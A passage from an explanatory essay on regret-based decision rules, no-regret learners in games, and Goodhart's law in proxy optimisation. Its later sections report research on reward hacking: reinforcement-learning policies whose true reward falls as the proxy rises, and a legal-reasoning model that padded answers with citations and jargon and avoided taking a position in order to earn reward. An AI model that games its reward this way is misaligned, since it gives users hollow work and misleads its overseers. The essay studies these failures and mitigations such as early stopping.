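Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, extend the analysis from auctions to games in general. They compare a player's earnings with the *Stackelberg value*, the most that the player can earn by committing to a single strategy, possibly a random mix, when the other player makes the best reply. Under mild assumptions, a player can earn very nearly this much against any no-regret learner. A player can sometimes earn more than this against a mean-based learner with three or more moves.

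In a version of their example, the first number in each cell is the opponent's payoff and the second is the learner's.

| Opponent's move | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

No fixed strategy earns the opponent more than 0, but playing Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500 earns about 990 against a learner who always picks the action with the best record so far. The learner plays Left until about round 505, when Left's small lead runs out, and then switches to Right. Middle would be the best reply to Bottom, but it would have lost 500 in the first half, and its record catches up only at the very end.

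The learner's total is 0, and no single move would have earned more, so external regret is again zero. *Swap regret* detects the mistake. It allows a different replacement for each option, applied to every round in which the player chose that option:

swap regret = max over *f* of Σ [*u*(*f*(*a*ₜ), *s*ₜ) − *u*(*a*ₜ, *s*ₜ)],

where *f* assigns a replacement to each option. Replacing Right with Middle would have earned the learner 1 in each of the last 495 rounds, so the swap regret is 495.

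Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can't earn noticeably more per round than the Stackelberg value from a learner with low swap regret. Any move such a learner plays often is close to the best reply to the opponent's mix of moves in the rounds where the learner plays it. The opponent could therefore have earned about as much from those rounds by committing to that mix, and no commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value.

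The protection also requires low swap regret. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows how to turn any situation in which an algorithm has high swap regret into a game where an opponent beats the Stackelberg value by at least half that regret. Learners can keep swap regret low by running a separate no-regret algorithm for each option and combining their outputs. In Hartline's analysis, this multiplies the bound on regret by the number of options, or by the square root of that number with a more refined method.

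Low swap regret limits what the opponent can gain, but it does not ensure that the learner earns much. Always defecting against tit-for-tat has zero swap regret, because replacing any defection with cooperation would have earned less against the same moves. Deng and colleagues show that every no-regret algorithm has low swap regret when there are only two options. Swap regret does not include the defector's loss of 196, because it is also calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed.

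*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) reports that, in ordinary games like the one above, no other algorithm does better than these in the long run against every possible opponent. Some classic no-regret algorithms do not meet this standard. But the standard is low, much like avoiding dominated options, and an algorithm can meet it while doing badly against tit-for-tat.

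Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) prove in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* that an opponent who doesn't know the learner's payoffs can't be sure of earning even the Stackelberg value, because some no-regret algorithms hide those payoffs too well. An opponent who knows in detail how the learner updates its strategy, however, can work out the payoffs from the learner's moves. The seller in the auction that takes almost the whole value of the items needs even less information, since the same design works for any distribution of values as long as the buyer is mean-based.

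Swap regret also protects each learner less when there are several. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sellers on an online marketplace whose owner can watch all their pricing algorithms. Even if every seller has low swap regret, the owner may gain by manipulating them jointly. The sellers can prevent this by using a coordinated set of algorithms, but these must compute a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies that are best replies to one another) in every round. Collina and colleagues prove that any fast alternative would give a fast general method for computing Nash equilibria, which standard assumptions in complexity theory rule out.

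### When low regret means good results

None of these problems arises for the farmer, because the weather does not respond to what the farmer plants. Arora and colleagues note that external regret and policy regret are the same in such cases. The benchmark is what the best single crop would actually have earned, and a farmer with low regret has earned nearly that much.

If each year's weather is also an independent draw with fixed probabilities, a no-regret algorithm eventually earns about as much per year as an expected utility maximiser who knew the probabilities from the start. Even simply planting the crop with the best record works well in this setting.

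Low regret is a less useful guarantee if the weather follows a pattern. Suppose wet, dry and mild years always come in that order. A farmer who notices can plant the best crop every year and average 18.67, but low regret only guarantees an average close to 13, which is what the best single crop yields. Some algorithms have low regret against a benchmark that may switch crops a limited number of times, which helps if the best crop changes occasionally but not if it changes almost every year.

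External regret is also a good guide in some games where the opponent reacts. Deng and colleagues show that in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, such as two-player poker, no opponent can earn noticeably more per round than the Stackelberg value from a no-regret learner. The learner therefore earns at least about as much as the best strategy could have guaranteed. Tit-for-tat punishes defection so heavily only because the prisoner's dilemma is not zero-sum. Both players can gain from cooperating, and a learner who treats the opponent's moves as fixed gives up that gain.

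## How optimising a proxy departs from what is valued

A player who always defects against tit-for-tat has no external regret, yet earns 104 when 300 was available. Anyone who took low external regret as a sign of success would be subject to Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a pattern in past statistics tends to break down once people try to use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply the law to exam results, citation counts and AI training.

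Stuart Armstrong's *The reverse Goodhart problem* separates two claims that share the name Goodhart. The first is that maximising a proxy brings less value than maximising value directly. This is true by definition whenever the proxy leads to a worse choice, so every loss of expected utility in the earlier examples fits it. The second is that value rises at first as someone increases the proxy, and then falls. This claim can be false, so it is the more useful test.

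Whether optimising a proxy reduces value depends on why the two differ. The proxy may contain errors, leave something out, or combine complete and accurate information in the wrong way. The farmer knows every entry in the crop table, so a bad choice of crop can only come from combining the entries wrongly. For choosers who know less, errors and omissions can also lead to bad choices.

### Errors in the score

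Suppose someone scores 100 options and chooses the one with the highest score. Each score is the option's true value plus an independent error, and values and errors both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 3.5 on average. Because values and errors vary equally, on average half of a high score is error, so the chosen option's true value is only about 1.8. The best of the 100 options has a true value of about 2.5, so the errors make the choice about 0.7 worse on average.

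In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named the tendency of the chosen option's score to exceed its true value. This happens even when the estimates are unbiased, because picking the highest score favours options with positive errors. If three options are all worth 0 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the winner's score exceeds its value by 0.85 on average. If the true values are 1 apart, the average gap is 0.54, and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. The original paper gave an average gap of 0.22 for the second case, but Smith and Winkler found a mistake in their simulation and published corrected figures in 2007.

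The optimiser's curse does not depend on regret or pairwise comparison. A farmer who estimated the expected utility of 100 crops from a few harvests, and planted the one with the highest estimate, should also expect that crop to fall short of its estimate.

Smith and Winkler propose using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with the chooser's prior beliefs. In the example with 100 options, this halves every score, so the winner's score predicts its value correctly, but the same option still wins. The correction changes the choice only when some scores are more reliable than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labelled 50. The labels on nine others are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of them is 60. These nine labels vary about as much as the dice alone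 would cause, so the boxes probably hold similar numbers of coins, close to the labels' average of 48.6. The box marked 50 is therefore the better choice, and each of the other nine did in fact hold only 45 coins.

With normally distributed errors, the winning option's value is on average lower than its proxy score, but searching more options still raises that value. Choosing the best of 10,000 options instead of 100 raises the winner's average score to about 5.4 and its average value to about 2.7.

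Rare, large errors are more dangerous. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model produces three kinds of answer, and the score overrates the rarest.

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Flawed | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

A single answer has an average quality of 0.74. If the model writes four and the user keeps the one with the highest score, the average rises to 0.84, because good answers beat fair ones and flawed ones seldom appear. If the model writes 100, at least one is flawed in 87% of cases, and the average falls to 0.47. This decline is Goodhart's law in the stronger sense, and it comes from searching through more answers, not from a change in how they are scored.

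El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the effect of optimising a proxy depends on how likely extreme errors are. They assume that errors are independent of value. If value has a ceiling and the errors follow an exponential distribution, value stops rising beyond a certain score but does not fall. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are far more common than under a bell curve, higher scores can go with lower value among the top options. In such cases, they find that selecting more strictly than the top 14% can be counterproductive even when the correlation between score and value is 0.99.

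Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that value and error are independent. When both are normally distributed and value varies more than error, value keeps rising with the score whatever the correlation between them. They call this case benign because choosing by the score does no harm, even though the score becomes almost useless for telling the top options apart. They also construct a case in which the worst options tend to have the largest errors. Raising the score then drives value towards its minimum, and does so faster when the errors have a lighter tail, the opposite of what one might expect from the independent case.

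### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sort these failures by their cause:

- **Regressional:** choosing a high score also selects for error, as in the optimiser's curse. No imperfect measure avoids this.
- **Extremal:** the search reaches conditions in which the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for.
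- **Causal:** the chooser's own action breaks the link. A teacher who changes the marks in the register raises the scores but not the learning.
- **Adversarial:** somebody with other aims exploits the measure. In the well-known story from colonial India, officials offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

The defector's zero regret is a causal failure, because their own moves provoke the opponent into responses that make every alternative look bad. The seller who gave items away before raising the price and the firm that adds a decoy project to a planner's menu cause adversarial failures. In all three cases, somebody can influence the benchmark. Neither kind of failure threatens a farmer with a fixed menu, because nobody can influence the weather.

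### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that omit part of what matters. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all be high at once, and each has a lowest possible level. The person gives an AI system a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the system increases the proxy's value step by step.

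If the system settles at a state that maximises the proxy, every attribute the proxy leaves out will be at its lowest possible level. If one of these were any higher, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes, and so raise the proxy.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Value is *x* + *y*, neither attribute can fall below 0, and resources limit them to combinations where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness alone. The table follows one path from (3, 3).

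| Stage | Happiness | Beauty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Further on | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Near the end | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Happiness at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The first gain in happiness doesn't reduce beauty, because the starting point leaves some resources unused. After that, every further gain in happiness reduces beauty by more than happiness rises. The best possible state has both attributes at about 3.32, for a value of 6.64.

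Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the loss can become arbitrarily large. One is compactness, which means roughly that, for any level of value, moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. The other is that the proxy omits an attribute that can fall low enough.

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. The happiness example satisfies it, but someone who starts at (2, 2), with a value of 4, ends up better off, at 4.25, because beauty cannot fall below 0, which limits the loss. Compactness also rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly fail for those functions too. If we map value in the example onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing the order of the states, compactness no longer holds, but maximising happiness still leads to the same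 bad state.

Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every state with the highest possible value, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its lowest level.
- **Actual Balance:** some unmentioned attribute is above its lowest level now, and every possible state with that attribute at its lowest is worse than the present.

If Minimal Balance holds, maximising the proxy cannot reach the best state. If Actual Balance holds, it also leads to a state worse than the starting point. The starting point (3, 3) meets both conditions, while (2, 2) meets only Minimal Balance. Neth defines the ideal proxy loss as how much worse the final state is than the best state, which is about 2.4 from either starting point. The actual proxy loss is how much worse the final state is than the starting point. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a slight improvement, from (2, 2).

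These conditions require much less than compactness does. Minimal Balance requires only a set of best states, and Actual Balance only an ordering of states, so neither depends on a scale of utility. But Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. The theorem establishes that the unmentioned attribute will fall to its lowest level, and Actual Balance is the assumption that this would be worse than the present. That assumption seems right for a university department that counts publications and ignores their quality, but other cases need an argument for it. The theorem also describes only the end of the process, for an optimiser with enough control to reach it, and does not show how early the harm begins.

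*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to systems whose objectives include all the attributes people care about, and finds conditions under which maximising those objectives is still catastrophic.

### Combining the right information wrongly

Pairwise rules can fail in this way even when the chooser knows every utility. Suppose there are 100 equally likely states and the chooser starts with any option. Each new option's utility is one unit higher than the previous option's in 99 states and 200 units lower in the remaining state, which is different each time. A chooser who prefers whichever option is more likely to turn out better will accept every new option, because it beats the previous one with probability 0.99. Yet each step changes expected utility by (99 − 200)/100 = −1.01.

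| Steps taken | Change in expected utility | States in which the latest option beats the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.01 | 99 |
| 10 | −10.1 | 90 |
| 50 | −50.5 | 50 |
| 100 | −101 | 0 |

Comparing the latest option with the original helps little. After ten steps the chooser has lost 10.1 on average, but the latest option still wins in 90 of the 100 states. The original wins in most states only after the 51st step. By the hundredth, every state has had one loss of 200 and 99 gains of 1, so the chooser is worse off by 101 in every state and holds an option dominated by the original. These losses come from the swaps alone, whereas the earlier example with shifted payoffs needed a trader to collect a fee at every swap.

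A chooser who follows regret theory would refuse all these steps, because a loss of 200 outweighs 99 gains of 1 once the differences are cubed. But the same chooser would accept a step that gains 100 in one state and loses 2 in each of the other 99, because the cubed gain is 1,000,000 and the cubed losses total 792. Each such step lowers expected utility by 0.98. After 100 of them, with the gain in a different state each time, the chooser is worse off by 98 in every state.

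Minimax regret does better in the ten-step case. If all 11 options are on the menu together, the original's largest regret is 10, which occurs in the states where the final option has gained 10. The largest regret of each other option is 200, so the rule selects the original.

Counting wins is often a reasonable simplification, because it agrees with expected utility when the differences between options are symmetrical (see the earlier discussion of median differences). But a search for options that win often will tend to find lopsided ones, which usually do slightly better than the alternatives but in rare cases do disastrously worse. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is an extremal failure, because the search itself leads to cases where counting wins no longer agrees with expected utility.

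The usual axioms of rational choice rule out this mistake, but not the omission of something valued. A chooser with transitive preferences who valued the original above the hundredth option could not accept all 100 swaps. But someone who maximises happiness and ignores beauty can satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Neth uses this point to argue that people can't avoid proxies simply by keeping their preferences consistent, because consistent preferences can still be the wrong ones.

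### Which rules make value fall

We can see whether a rule shows Goodhart's law in the stronger sense by ordering the options by the quantity the rule optimises and checking how expected utility changes. We can start with the crop table, where each crop's win probability is an average over its two rivals.

| Crop | Average win probability | Largest regret | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 33% | 12 | 12 |
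| Maize | 50% | 16 | 13 |
| Millet | 67% | 30 | 8.67 |

Improving either proxy raises expected utility at first and then lowers it. The win probability rises from wheat to maize to millet, while expected utility goes from 12 to 13 to 8.67. The largest regret falls in the reverse order, from 30 for millet to 16 for maize and 12 for wheat, while expected utility goes from 8.67 to 13 to 12.

The two proxies differ in how much harm optimising them can do. An option's largest regret is an upper limit on its loss of expected utility, so a farmer who could reduce it to zero would have the best crop. Reducing the largest regret therefore lowers the limit on the loss, even when it also lowers expected utility. A high win probability sets no such limit. If maize were worth 3,000 in a wet year, a farmer who counted wins would still plant millet and give up 994. Training a language model on people's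 pairwise choices carries a similar risk when a minority has much more at stake.

The limit on regret protects the chooser only while the set of options stays fixed. Suppose an employer pays a farm manager for keeping regret low, and the manager also decides which seeds to stock. The manager can cut the largest regret from 12 to 0 by stocking only wheat, without growing any more of it.

In repeated games, a player can do the same thing through an opponent. Over 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns 300 with an external regret of 200, cooperating for the first 50 rounds and then defecting earns 204 with a regret of 100, and always defecting earns 104 with a regret of 0. Defecting only in the last round earns slightly more than always cooperating, but each round earlier that the player starts defecting lowers both regret and earnings. External regret against an opponent who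 reacts is therefore the clearest case of Goodhart's law among these rules.

Other rules merely disagree with expected utility. In Podgorski's case of yesterday's deposit, the loss can be arbitrarily large, but it grows without any change in the margins that the rule compares, so it does not come from optimising a proxy. Under Robert's theory, the loss is bounded if no utility is negative. Minimising expected regret causes no loss of expected utility, however strongly it is pursued.

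### When the proxy is too cautious

Optimising a proxy can also raise what someone values by more than it raises the proxy. Let *U* be a proxy for *V*, and suppose that increasing *U* eventually makes *V* fall. Armstrong considers someone who values 2*U* − *V* instead of *V*. If *U* rises by 10 while *V* falls by 5, 2*U* − *V* rises by 25, which is more than the rise in *U*. Armstrong calls this the reverse Goodhart problem.

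In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong gives the example of a factory that should make nails (*V*) but maximises the number of straight pieces of metal (*U*). At the extreme, it makes a great deal of metal and hardly any nails. This would make 2*U* − *V* very large, but nobody values that quantity. In the comments on *The reverse Goodhart problem*, critics object that 2*U* − *V* rises with the proxy because it contains the proxy. Armstrong replies that the mathematics applies equally to *V* and 2*U* − *V*, so an expectation that value will fall must come from something we know about human values. The relevant fact might be that people value many things that compete for the same resources, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model suggests.

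Armstrong's more natural example is someone who cares about average welfare but maximises the welfare of whoever is worst off. The average can never be lower than the minimum, so raising the minimum far enough must raise the average. The same holds for maximin, which chooses the option whose worst result is best. A smaller rise in the minimum can still lower the average. Moving from maize to wheat raises the farmer's worst harvest from 0 to 8 but lowers the average from 13 to 12. However, value cannot fall arbitrarily far while this kind of proxy rises, as it can when the proxy is a count of wins.

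### Experiments with learning systems

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, a way of acting in each situation, by trying to collect as much reward as it can. In *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) tested how often optimising a flawed reward eventually lowers the true one. They generated many small artificial problems, such as crossing a grid or walking past a cliff edge. For each problem, they chose a true reward at random and made a series of proxies by mixing it with another random reward in different proportions. They then trained policies to optimise each proxy progressively harder. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell. The figure depends on how they chose the problems and proxies, but it shows that the fall is common, though not typical.

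Their explanation is geometric. Each policy corresponds to a point in a many-sided solid, and the point's coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Each reward corresponds to a direction. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, moving along it from the interior raises both rewards. Eventually the path hits a wall of the solid and has to slide along it, which may raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Similarly, in two dimensions, the path from (3, 3) moves straight towards more happiness until it reaches the limit on resources, then slides along that limit and loses beauty. Each wall bends the path further from the proxy's direction, which is why the danger grows with more optimisation.

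Karwowski and colleagues also describe work by Leo Gao and others, who trained a language model against a learned reward and measured its quality by a more trusted one. Quality rose and then fell, and it fell less steeply when the learned reward came from a larger model or more data. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined the usual safeguard, a penalty for moving far from the original model. If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some policies can get arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the original model. The learned rewards that Kwa and colleagues measured seemed to have light tails, for which the penalty works, but they warn that future rewards may not.

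*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a case closer to practical use. A model trained for legal reasoning earned reward for surface features of its answers and lost none for failing to reach a conclusion, so the best policy was never to commit to one. After training, the model wrote longer answers with more citations and jargon and avoided taking a position. On 84 test cases, the proxy rose but the true measure did not. This result supports the weaker form of Goodhart's law more clearly than the stronger one.

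*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will do worse than an agent acting on no information at all, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. A less capable agent with the same proxy can do better than the uninformed agent, because it cannot reach the extreme states in which the proxy fails.

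### Stopping early

If value rises before it falls, optimisation should stop near the peak, but *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that for general-purpose AI nobody can locate the peak in advance. Karwowski and colleagues instead choose a stopping point by assuming a limit on the angle between the proxy's direction and the true one. They measure how much the proxy gains per unit of distance moved, and stop when this falls below a fraction of the fastest possible rate. The fraction is the sine of the largest angle considered possible, so for a proxy that might be 30 degrees off, training stops when the rate of gain drops below half the maximum.

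In Neth's example, the angle between happiness alone and happiness plus beauty is 45 degrees, so the method stops when happiness rises at less than 71% of full speed. Happiness rises at full speed until it reaches 3.58. After that, each further unit of happiness means losing 1.5 units of beauty, and happiness rises by only 0.55 per unit of distance, or 55% of full speed. The method therefore stops at once, with a value of 6.58 out of a possible 6.64.

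In the experiments, the stopping rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of that reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem. The rule stops optimisation as soon as any possible true reward within the assumed angle of the proxy would start to fall, even if most would keep rising. If the actual angle is larger than assumed, the protection can disappear altogether.

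Neth describes a simpler version for people who can tell whether things are getting better or worse but not by how much. They pursue the proxy until things get worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. This suits public policy when the effects show up quickly. But some harms appear late, and a decline may have causes other than pursuing the proxy, such as a natural disaster.

### Changing the proxy

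Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest updating the proxy as conditions change. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the extra value it brings per unit of resources used. At the point (4, 2) in the happiness example, a small gain in happiness uses four times the resources of an equal gain in beauty, so beauty's sensitivity is four times as high. The person should now tell the system to pursue beauty. If the system always trades between the most and least sensitive attributes and leaves the others alone, it eventually reaches the best possible state.

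This works in theory because the person can measure every attribute and knows how much each one matters. Neth objects that someone with that information would hardly need a proxy. Using several proxies helps when their errors are independent, but they may all omit the same thing.

Holding the unmentioned attributes fixed requires less knowledge. In the example, the system would raise happiness to 3.58, leave beauty at 3, and then stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under this restriction any gain in a suitable proxy is also a gain in what the person values. The person doesn't need to know how valuable beauty is, but the system needs a list of the attributes to leave unchanged, which may be long.

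A chooser who has been counting wins but already knows the utilities and probabilities can fix this much more easily by averaging the utilities, which stops the ten-step decline at the first step.

### Choosing for the worst case

A person who does not know how a proxy will fail could use maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, that person would switch the system off immediately, because while it runs it might accept an enormous loss in an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes. The person then gets no benefit from the system, just as Savage's ladder owner, who replaces the ladder whatever the test shows, gets no benefit from the test.

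Minimax regret also takes into account the gain missed by switching the system off. Suppose running the system could bring a gain of 10 or a loss of 4. Maximin favours switching it off, but minimax regret favours keeping it running, because the largest regret is 4 with the system on and 10 with it off. When the possible loss has no limit, as in the model, both rules favour switching it off.

Worst-case methods become useful once something limits how bad the proxy can be. Karwowski and colleagues derive a training method that maximises the guaranteed reward across all true rewards within a given angle of the proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against a set of possible rewards, limited to those that correlate well enough with the true one. Both methods require the chooser to decide how wrong the proxy might be. If the allowance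 is too small, the guarantee may not cover the true reward, and if it is too large, the method gives up value to guard against errors the proxy does not have.
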